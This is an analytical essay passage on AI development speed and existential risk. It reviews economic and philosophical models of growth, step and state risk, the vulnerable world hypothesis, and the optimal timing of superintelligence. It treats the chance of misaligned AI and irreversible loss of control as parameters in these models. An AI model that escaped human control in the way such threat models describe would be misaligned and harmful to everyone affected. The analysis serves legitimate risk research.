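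Forecasters agree much more closely about catastrophe in general. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance that something kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 9 percent, and its specialists put it at 20 percent. The 2026 panel's experts put it at 15 percent if AI progress is rapid. All three groups could be wrong, but a true figure below 1 percent would be surprising, given how close the world has already come to nuclear war. The natural background risk is also known well enough for any practical purpose, because even its strict upper limit is under 1 percent a century. Nobody can yet estimate to within a factor of ten the risk of extinction from AI, the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, or the risk from unforeseen dangers.

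The effect of changing course is even less certain. The panel's experts put the danger about five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, and Christiano thinks full speed would raise the risk significantly. The policy of continuing would have to reduce the danger through better safety work while progress stayed rapid, and neither estimate measures how much of the danger such work could remove.

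## Does continued progress raise or lower the total risk?

Faster progress brings new dangers sooner. It also shortens the time the world spends exposed to old ones, such as large nuclear arsenals, and makes people richer, which may make them more willing to pay for safety. If those benefits are large enough, faster progress lowers the total risk.

The fullest analysis is *Existential Risk and Growth*, in which Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that we usually don't have to choose between consumption and safety. In a revised version (2025), they conclude that the rate of technological growth with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth would increase both consumption and safety.

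### How faster growth could make the world safer

Suppose first that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, and that nobody does anything about it. The cumulative hazard is then

H = ∫ (h(A) / v(A)) dA

where h(A) is the hazard rate at a given level of technology and v(A) is the speed at which the world passes through that level. The world passes through each level once, so doubling the speed through some stretch halves the danger from that stretch. This holds even while technology is making the world more dangerous. People living through the acceleration would see the hazard rate climb faster than before and might well think it a mistake, yet the total would be lower.

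The exception is when the hazard rate never falls far enough towards zero. H is then infinite, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, and temporarily speeding up progress can't change that.

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can trade consumption for safety. The hazard rate becomes

h = c · A^α · x^β

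- A is the level of technology, which they measure by the most that people could consume with it.
- x, between 0 and 1, is the share of that potential that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for things like pandemic detection or by doing without risky products.
- c is a constant that sets the overall scale of the danger.
- α (alpha) sets how steeply danger rises with technology if x stays the same.
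- β (beta) sets how steeply danger falls as people give up more.

If α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard rate doubles when technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share of what it offers. If they instead keep consumption at its old level and put all the gains into safety, x halves, x² falls to a quarter, and the hazard rate falls to 2 × ¼, or half its old level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so that this option always exists.

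Richer people are more willing to give up consumption for safety because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. At γ = 1.5, a common estimate, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of a little more of it by nearly two thirds. A poor society therefore adopts risky technologies as they arrive, and the hazard rate rises. Past a certain level of wealth, it starts to give up a growing share of its potential consumption, and the hazard rate falls. This rise and fall is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists use for pollution, which often gets worse as a country industrialises and better once it is rich.

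The hazard rate falls fast enough to allow long-term survival only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow because its sum over time still grows without limit. If γ is below 1, the rate levels off above zero. But the planner doesn't need to care much about the distant future to spend enough on safety. In the main simulation, the planner does so even while discounting future welfare by 2 percent a year.

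That simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate reaches 0.1 percent a year today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself from now on. If technology instantly advanced by ten years today, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

This is a small gain for skipping a decade. It would disappear if the hurry also raised the step risk from AI from 10 percent to 11 percent. The model gives a reason not to fear growth in general, but a much weaker reason to rush any particular technology. Its result applies only when all technologies accelerate together, so it doesn't cover speeding up AI while biosecurity keeps its old pace.

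The result also depends on good policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves over time regardless of technology. Let the hazard rate be A · x, where A is the level of technology and x falls with time t as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance is zero. Safety from laws and treaties can follow this pattern, because legislatures don't deliberate twice as fast when research moves twice as fast.

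There is some evidence that real societies follow the curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds models of this kind consistent with the data and interprets the sharp rise in alternative energy research as a shift towards safety. But pollution is an easy case, because it gets worse gradually and the people it harms survive to complain about it. A society might reduce pollution as it grows richer and still do little about a catastrophe that has never happened.

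AI companies' incentives also differ from the planner's. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the curve may never turn down if people fail to coordinate, or if a powerful AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that consumption is adding to the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. They also point out that their argument supports regulating dangerous technologies, because growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

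### When each advance carries the danger

A virology lab may create a new pathogen, or a company may switch on an AI whose behaviour nobody can predict. To allow for such step risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of progress, v, to the hazard function:

h = c · A^α · v^ζ · x^β

The new exponent, ζ (zeta), sets how steeply the hazard rate rises with the speed of progress. Policy aside, doubling the speed halves the time each stretch of progress takes but multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ. If ζ is 1, the hazard rate doubles and the total risk is unchanged. The economist Charles Jones has modelled technology as this case, a game of Russian roulette in which only the number of shots matters. If ζ is 2, the hazard rate quadruples and the total risk doubles. If ζ is 0.5, the total risk falls by about 30 percent.

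Nobody has measured ζ for frontier AI, but it is plausibly above 1, because a company that moves twice as fast has less time to study each model before it builds the next.

A good policy response makes faster progress safer here too. Once society is giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values above. Much of this leeway comes from assuming that one safety measure protects against every experiment under way at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like that, but protective equipment doesn't, since every laboratory needs its own.

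Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the revised paper that if ζ is above 1, the safest growth rate may be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all ..." (reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). A positive rate can still be very slow. If ζ is 2 and policy stays fixed, the safest speed is the one at which new advances and existing technology cause equal danger per year. If advances now cause a hundred times as much danger as existing technology, the safest speed is a tenth of the present one.

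### Trading step risk for time

An example with invented numbers shows how much extra step risk is worth accepting for the sake of speed. Suppose the world is in a dangerous period that will last 50 years, with a state hazard of 0.2 percent a year, and that the technology that ends the period carries a step risk of 10 percent. The chance of getting through both is

e^(−0.002 × 50) × 0.90 = 0.905 × 0.90 = 0.814

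so the total risk is about 18.6 percent. If progress doubles in speed, the period lasts 25 years, and the chance of getting through it rises to e^(−0.05), or 0.951. Call the new step risk p. Doubling the speed is worthwhile only if

0.951 × (1 − p) > 0.814

which means that p must stay below about 14.4 percent. If haste pushes the step risk to 12 percent, the total falls to 16.3 percent and speed has paid off. If it pushes the step risk to 20 percent, the total rises to 23.9 percent.

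The answer changes a great deal with the state hazard. The table keeps the 50 years and the 10 percent.

| State hazard per year | Total risk at normal speed | Highest step risk at which doubling the speed still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 14.4% |
| 0.1% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| 0.01% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| 0.001% | 10.0% | 10.02% |

Haste can add more than four percentage points to the step risk in the top row before it raises the total risk, but only about 0.02 points in the bottom row. The second row uses today's hazard rate from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and the bottom row uses Ord's estimate for nuclear war, converted to an annual rate. People who disagree about whether nuclear war could end humanity's prospects should therefore also disagree about how fast to build AI, even if they agree on how dangerous AI is.

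With the same numbers, slowing down can raise the total risk. If the state hazard is 0.2 percent a year, halving the speed of progress stretches the period from 50 to 100 years, which lowers the total risk only if the extra time cuts the step risk from 10 percent to below about 0.5 percent. If the state hazard is 0.01 percent a year, cutting the step risk to just below 9.5 percent is enough.

### The danger of standing still

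Stagnation would hold the hazard rate where it is, and unless that rate is zero, a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Aschenbrenner, in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, concluded that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". People in a stagnant world would keep their nuclear weapons and never become rich enough to care sufficiently about the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard rate might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster.

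Very slow growth has the same result. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, humanity would have a chance of lasting survival only if that power were greater than five, using the simulation's values.

These results apply over an unlimited future. If the risk of existential catastrophe were 0.1 percent a year, a world that froze progress would have an even chance of lasting almost 700 years, and a ten-year freeze would carry a total risk of about 1 percent. Aschenbrenner warned in an earlier draft that even a short stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future, but the later simulation doesn't support that. A commenter in the 2019 discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised a similar problem with the case for faster growth. The draft's graphs covered hundreds of years, while people worried about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100, and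 faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years.

The draft also found that if larger economies are much more dangerous and research quickly gets harder, it may be impossible to avoid a catastrophe at any speed of progress.

A halt to frontier AI would not be stagnation in this sense. Economic growth and most research, including in medicine and energy, would continue, though without whatever help more capable AI would have given. The stagnation argument is strong against a permanent freeze on all technology, which hardly anyone proposes, but weak against a pause in one field.

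### Does general progress change the long-run outcome?

Paul Christiano, whose estimate of near-term takeover risk is among the highest, argued in 2014 that general progress matters less for the distant future than most people think. He thought society undervalued the benefits of progress to people now, but he doubted that we could extrapolate from them to the distant future. Better technology improves life at the time and leads to better technology later, which fully explains why progress and welfare have risen together. But progress has to level off long before humanity comes to an end. By a calculation Christiano borrowed from the economist Robin Hanson, if growth continued at a hundredth of its current rate for a hundredth of the sun's remaining life, every atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10^140 times as much as all of modern society. Our distant descendants will live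 after progress has leveled off, whether or not we speed it up now. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, and then the same things would have happened a hundred years early.

Christiano argued that faster progress would do little to help humanity survive. Nearly all the problems that could permanently change humanity's future are of our own making, he reasoned, so faster progress brings them forward almost as fast as the means to solve them. He thought it far more important to change how fast people learn to solve problems relative to how fast they create them, which is the idea behind differential development.

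In the terms of the model, Christiano treats the danger as step risk with ζ equal to 1. His disagreement with Trammell and Aschenbrenner is therefore mostly about how much state risk there is. Natural risk, probably no more than 0.1 percent a century, is too small to make speed valuable. Nuclear weapons are the strongest counterexample, and Christiano allows that a particularly bad nuclear war might be an exception. If it is, getting past the age of large arsenals sooner has lasting value. Otherwise, a general speed-up does little for the long run, and the case for continuing depends on its benefits to people alive now and in the near future.

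### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis is a more pessimistic account of where progress leads. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are technologies that help people, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but it would have no way of putting one back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear explosion had turned out to need only materials that anyone could buy. More than one person would have set one off.

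According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, humanity will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things almost everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use nearly any weapon. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Humanity could recover from such losses, so the hypothesis doesn't imply that anything will end its prospects.

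Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing the mix of people's motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, and creating effective global governance. He sees limited scope for the first two, which leaves policing and governance. His most detailed illustration is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that constantly records sound and video while AI looks for signs of forbidden activity. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and he recognises that such a system could serve a tyranny.

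The hypothesis in effect challenges the assumption that β exceeds α. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people can always make themselves safer by giving up enough consumption. If one person in a million can destroy a city with household goods, no ordinary level of safety spending will be enough, and continued growth makes things worse. Bostrom's remedies are meant to make safety spending effective again, but they would restrict liberty, a loss the model leaves out.

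Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes on the economics of progress, replied that inventions are not independent draws, because one technology can make another harmless. Strict surveillance of laboratories would reduce the danger of bioterrorism, but so would cheap and quick vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems. His simplest case is an urn with one black ball and one white ball that is its antidote. A civilisation that draws one ball at a time has an even chance of drawing the black one first, but it always survives if it draws both at once. Tabarrok argues that if every black ball has an antidote, more people drawing at once makes the world safer.

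He makes a similar argument about speed. Suppose a dangerous invention is 10 years away and its antidote is 20 years away, so the world will be vulnerable for 10 years. If progress doubles in speed, they arrive in 5 and 10 years, and the vulnerable period shrinks to 5 years.

Doubling the speed of research halves the vulnerable period only if an antidote protects people as soon as somebody invents it. If manufacturing and distribution take another three years regardless, the period falls only from 13 years to 8. Further acceleration can never bring it below three years, and may open several such periods at once. Some black balls might do their damage the day they are discovered, leaving no time for an antidote. The two-ball urn also assumes that every dangerous invention has an antidote, which is the point in dispute.

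Tabarrok's criticism of the remedies is stronger. Regulators have to recognise a black ball in advance, and restrictions often bind the wrong people. An international ban on enriching uranium with lasers would stop companies that want to generate electricity, but North Korea would ignore it. A global surveillance state might also block the research that produces antidotes, with no rival state left to correct the mistake. He concludes that Bostrom's plan would probably increase existential risk overall. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because nobody has a good estimate of how dangerous such a state would be. But his criticism is a fair reason to try vaccines and protective equipment before universal surveillance, even for someone who finds the hypothesis plausible.

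### Will a safe era follow?

Anyone who hopes to get past a period of danger, which Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", has to assume that a safer one will follow. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that people usually assert this hypothesis without much defence, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with him on this point.

The assumption affects the value of safety work as well as speed. Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is one in six every century, forever. Humanity would then complete five more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk while leaving every later century's unchanged would raise that average to six. The extra century is well worth having, but it is far less than the vast future that usually motivates the work. Securing that future requires the risk to fall to nearly zero and stay there.

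Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the growth model, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the current one survives the criticism. It does supply a mechanism that the hypothesis previously lacked, in which rich people want safety and have enough technology to provide it. But the model can't establish that safety stays affordable. The planner succeeds because the model sets β above α and γ above 1. The evidence for γ, which comes from how people value ordinary consumption, is reasonably good. There is no comparable evidence for β, since it would require knowing how much protection people could buy against technologies they haven't invented.

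There are other routes to a safe era. Self-sustaining settlements beyond Earth would protect against a pandemic or a nuclear war, though probably not against a hostile superintelligence that could follow people there. An aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably pursues the goals its developers intend, might prevent most other catastrophes. Many people who expect a safe era soon are relying on an aligned superintelligence to bring it about, even though building one may be the most dangerous step in the time of perils.

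### The test applied to AI

If an aligned superintelligence would remove most other risks, each year without it prolongs our exposure to them. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, weighed that exposure against the benefit of more time for alignment research. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would cut this chance by about one percentage point.

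To estimate the risk of waiting, he used Ord's figures, which put the combined risk from natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics at about 0.003 percent a year. One year of alignment research would therefore reduce risk by about 300 times as much as a year of waiting would add. If humanity faced no other threats, it could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

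But other dangerous technologies may arrive while AI is delayed. Ord's estimates of the existential risk this century from engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other known human-made dangers combine to about 8 percent, close to his 10 percent for AI. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it might protect humanity from these other dangers. If it comes last, humanity has to face each of them without its help and then face the risk from AI as well. McAleese concluded that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI risk is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it if AI risk is relatively low.

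That rule can mislead because the choice depends on how much a year's delay changes each risk. Spread evenly over a century, the other step risks add about 0.08 percentage points a year. This is a twelfth of the reduction in risk that McAleese estimates a year of alignment research achieves, so on his numbers delay reduces risk by much more than it adds, even though the two risks are similar in total. This would remain true until the research became much less productive.

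The size of delay's advantage depends on a guess about how much a year of research reduces AI risk, which McAleese considered accurate to within a factor of ten. If the reduction is only 0.1 percentage points, it barely offsets the other step risks. If we also include the state hazard of 0.1 percent a year from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, delay raises total risk. The comparison also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would remove the other dangers entirely. AI that arrives early could make some of them worse first, for instance by helping people design pathogens before it helps anyone stop them.

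McAleese considered risk over years and decades. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same accounting to a much shorter period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that, at full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of control. In Gan's scenario, half of the risk comes from running models and half from advancing to stronger ones. Slowing down increases the first risk, because models run for longer, and leaves the second unchanged, so it helps only if people learn something useful in the extra time.

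A rule that reserves computing power for customers and safety work would stretch the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this delay raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. If instead each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, waiting twelve months at the start adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, but the knowledge people gain in that time cuts the rest from 1.386 to 0.493. That reduction is about fifty times the increase. Gan worked backwards to the 8.3 percent from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime could bring the risk down to 40 percent, rather than measuring it.

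Waiting adds little risk at the start of Gan's scenario because the models are still relatively weak. By the end, a model without any protection from safety research would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, or about a 94 percent chance of catastrophe in the first month of running it.

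## How much risk are the benefits of continuing worth?

People want more from technology than survival, so a course that raises the total risk could still be worth taking if it brought large enough benefits. Advanced AI might make people far richer and let them live much longer. Published estimates of the highest extinction risk worth accepting for those gains range from about a thousandth of one percent to anything short of certain extinction. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about what people value, rather than about AI.

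### Wealth against extinction

Charles Jones modelled the choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Society decides how many years, T, to run the AI, and survivors then keep the standard of living they have reached. The aim is to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, c₀ is consumption today, and u is the welfare a person gets from a year of consumption, on a scale where death is zero. The first part of the expression is the chance of surviving, and the second is how good life is for survivors.

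Suppose each additional year of AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Another year is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. Americans today value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times their annual consumption. That ratio rises as they grow richer, and they should switch the AI off when it reaches ten.

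How soon that happens depends on γ, the exponent from the previous section that sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The ratio reaches ten after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much as today and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. If γ is 2, the ratio reaches ten after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. At the common estimate of 1.5, the same formula gives about eight years and 8 percent.

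Doubling the yearly risk to 2 percent cuts g/δ to five, which is already below six, so society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones made up both risk figures to show how much the result depends on them. Since real estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of thousands, the model can't settle whether to go ahead.

In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

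| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and doubles lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, doubling lifespans justifies several times as much risk as unlimited wealth does. Whenever γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good money can make a year of life. At γ = 2, an average American's welfare today is 6 out of a possible 7, so no amount of money can improve a year of life by more than a sixth, and ordinary growth would deliver much of that anyway. The value of living longer is not capped in this way. Jones discounts the future by 2 percent a year, of which 1 percent is the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5 percent and multiplies the value of the future by 2/1.5, or four thirds. A 25 percent chance of extinction would cancel that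 gain.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds that the acceptable risk falls much more steeply as γ rises. In one of their cases, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year but might be misaligned and kill everyone immediately. With a 3 percent discount rate, a planner acting for humanity would accept a 45 percent chance of extinction at γ = 1, but only 0.28 percent at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent at γ = 2. At γ = 0.7, where welfare has no ceiling, the planner would accept any risk short of certainty.

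Much of that collapse comes from how the model measures consumption. It uses multiples of the subsistence level, and its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At γ = 2, they would already have 99.998 percent of the greatest possible welfare, so more wealth could add almost nothing. Jones's equivalent figure is 86 percent. If people today consumed 50 times subsistence, Growiec and Prettner's formula would allow a risk of about 9 percent at γ = 1.5 and 1 percent at γ = 2. Those answers are still cautious, but they are close to Jones's. Growiec and Prettner's model also leaves out longer lives, which made the biggest difference in Jones's model.

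### Bostrom's case for going ahead

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today and asks what would give them the longest life expectancy. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some major medical advance everyone now alive will die too. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

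The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this by taking the median age, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of about 73. He assumes that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07 percent a year. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, going ahead lengthens the average life when

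(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This means the risk p must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that life expectancy with superintelligence would be 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the break-even risk would be one in three.

A gamble with a 96 percent chance of killing everyone passes this test because the test compares only launching immediately with never launching. Jones acknowledged a similar gap in his own model, noting that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses, and in 2025 corrected a coding error that had hidden cases where pausing was the best choice. Most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait.

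### How long to wait

Delaying superintelligence by a year gives the average person about a 2.5 percent chance of dying before it arrives, but it also makes the launch safer. Suppose the risk of failure is 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of that risk each year. Waiting a year would raise the chance of a safe launch by two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during the wait and lose their 80 percent chance of benefiting, which averages to a loss of two points per person, about equal to the gain.

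Solving Bostrom's model exactly, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40.
- m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, about 0.105 if it removes 10 percent a year.

With these values, p* is 18.6 percent. A world that starts at 10 percent risk should launch immediately, one that starts at 20 percent should wait eight months, and one that starts at 50 percent should wait 9.4 years. The formula reproduces the paper's results apart from one misprint. A reader who rebuilt the model pointed out that for a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.

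The best delay is shorter when safety work is very fast or very slow. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90 percent a year, because the work is soon done. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, the best delay is zero, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the small gain in safety.

Bostrom then adds further assumptions one at a time. In the table, each row keeps those above it.

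| What the model counts | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| Each extra year worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

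Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the centuries people might gain but barely reduces the weight given to dying soon. A better life after launch shortens the wait because people then lose more with each year of delay. The last row accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. For example, few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

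These changes matter most when safety work is slow. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, a world that starts with a 50 percent risk waits about 7 to 11 years in every row. Even with all the assumptions in place, that world launches while the risk is still 21 percent. The model therefore implies that long delays are justified in a dangerous world, but also that launching can be justified with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

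Bostrom's best-known recommendation, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", rests on the further assumption that safety work is most productive once developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then examine and test that system and use it to help with their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five more years and 2 percent a year after that. The first 1.3 years cut the risk nearly in half, and each later year reduces it much less. With a starting risk of either 20 or 50 percent, the best pause lasts exactly 1.3 years.

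The same assumption can justify hurrying to reach AGI. If AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 20 percent, and safety work before AGI removes only 5 percent of the risk a year, the best policy in the model is to skip all five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years once AGI arrives. Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate the idea, and the case for hurrying depends on the guess that safety work speeds up so sharply at the end. It also depends on the pause being possible. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months, so no company could stop for 1.3 years and stay ahead unless its rivals stopped too.

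In another version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is but can run tests. They launch earlier if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, which works better than fixing a date in advance. AI companies are supposed to do something similar under the continuing policy, and this works only if they are willing to delay a launch when a test fails.

### What the comparison leaves out

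The 97 percent figure assumes that nothing except superintelligence can greatly extend life. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that the paper models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance that biotechnology will defeat ageing in the next few decades. If there were a 20 percent chance that people alive today would reach a 1,400-year life expectancy without superintelligence, their average life expectancy would be 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1,400, or 312 years, and the break-even risk would drop to 78 percent. At a 50 percent chance, it would be 49 percent.

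When another reader brought up cryonics (preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them), Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. But hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, and longevity research has been slow, though he suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. In his model, if the death rate fell to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI became possible, the best pause from a 50 percent starting risk would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a lower discount rate. So the argument for longer lives also supports using AI for medicine while holding back more general systems.

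The simple rule also assumes that a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a long and good life. Another reader feared that AI might obey a few powerful people who then dominated everyone else forever. If life under their rule were as bad as a long free life would be good, each percentage point of risk of that outcome would count as much as two points of extinction risk. A 10 percent chance of such domination would lower the break-even risk of extinction from 97 percent to 77 percent.

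Other critics object to measuring what people want in years of life. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit points out that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. The mathematician Olle Häggström goes further in *Full speed ahead!*, where he guesses that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a life of a thousand years. He thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He also accuses Bostrom of making a case for speed that Bostrom can disown when challenged.

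Bostrom replied to Kulveit that he was only working out what follows from this moral view, since it might be one part of a more plausible view, and was not defending it as correct. He also separated what would be good for people from who should decide. A patient makes the final choice about surgery but still benefits from knowing the odds. He added that the actual decision probably won't come from the most legitimate process, so it is useful to know which decision to push for.

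That answers the charge that the analysis is pointless, but the surgery comparison is still flawed. A surgeon operates only on patients who agree, and one patient's death doesn't kill the others, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk at once, including people who refused. The model doesn't account for this difference. As Jones says of his own version, it treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because either way each person has a 10 percent chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, and if they are right, the acceptable risk is lower than the model implies.

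Consent is especially hard to get because people's interests conflict. In Bostrom's formula, if safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, someone with ten years to live should want to launch once the risk falls to 48 percent, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 13 percent. The poor may also have more to gain. In Jones's model, a year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to someone who consumes less, so poorer people should accept more risk for growth. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best launch date earlier.

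That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the benefits reach the worst-off, and on how one values a very long life. Some people think that dying at thirty is a tragedy but that living far beyond seventy adds little. On that view, the old have little to gain from a launch and the young have much to lose, so the best launch date is much later. Bostrom replies that people undervalue a very long life because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The patients clearly wanted to go on living, but their answers only weakly support a gamble, since most would not give up much of their remaining time for a better life.

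### Whose future counts

Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, which holds that what matters is the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway, not whether extra people come to exist. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion people. The loss of all later generations does not make it worse, because those people would never exist to miss out.

In 2003 Bostrom had come close to the opposite conclusion by counting every possible future life. Delay is bad on that view too, because the stars burn through energy that could have supported huge numbers of people. But delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of its future, the same expected loss as one percentage point of existential risk. Anyone who counts all future lives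 equally should therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Bostrom still says very long delays could be the best choice on this view, though he left a fuller analysis for later work.

An estimate like this holds only if the future is long. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, as in the previous section's example, one percentage point of risk would be worth only about five years of history.

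Counting future people can justify accepting either less risk or more, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brought wealth but not longer lives, Jones finds that the acceptable one-off risk would fall to zero as the discount rate did, because no amount of wealth would make up for losing an endless future. But if AI also halved the death rate, a very low discount rate would raise the acceptable risk to over 90 percent, since longer lives would benefit every later generation. That result depends partly on a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever when people live longer. With a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50 percent. Both results assume that humanity must take the risk now or never have longer lives. If later generations could get the same medicine more safely, a planner with a low discount rate would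 wait.

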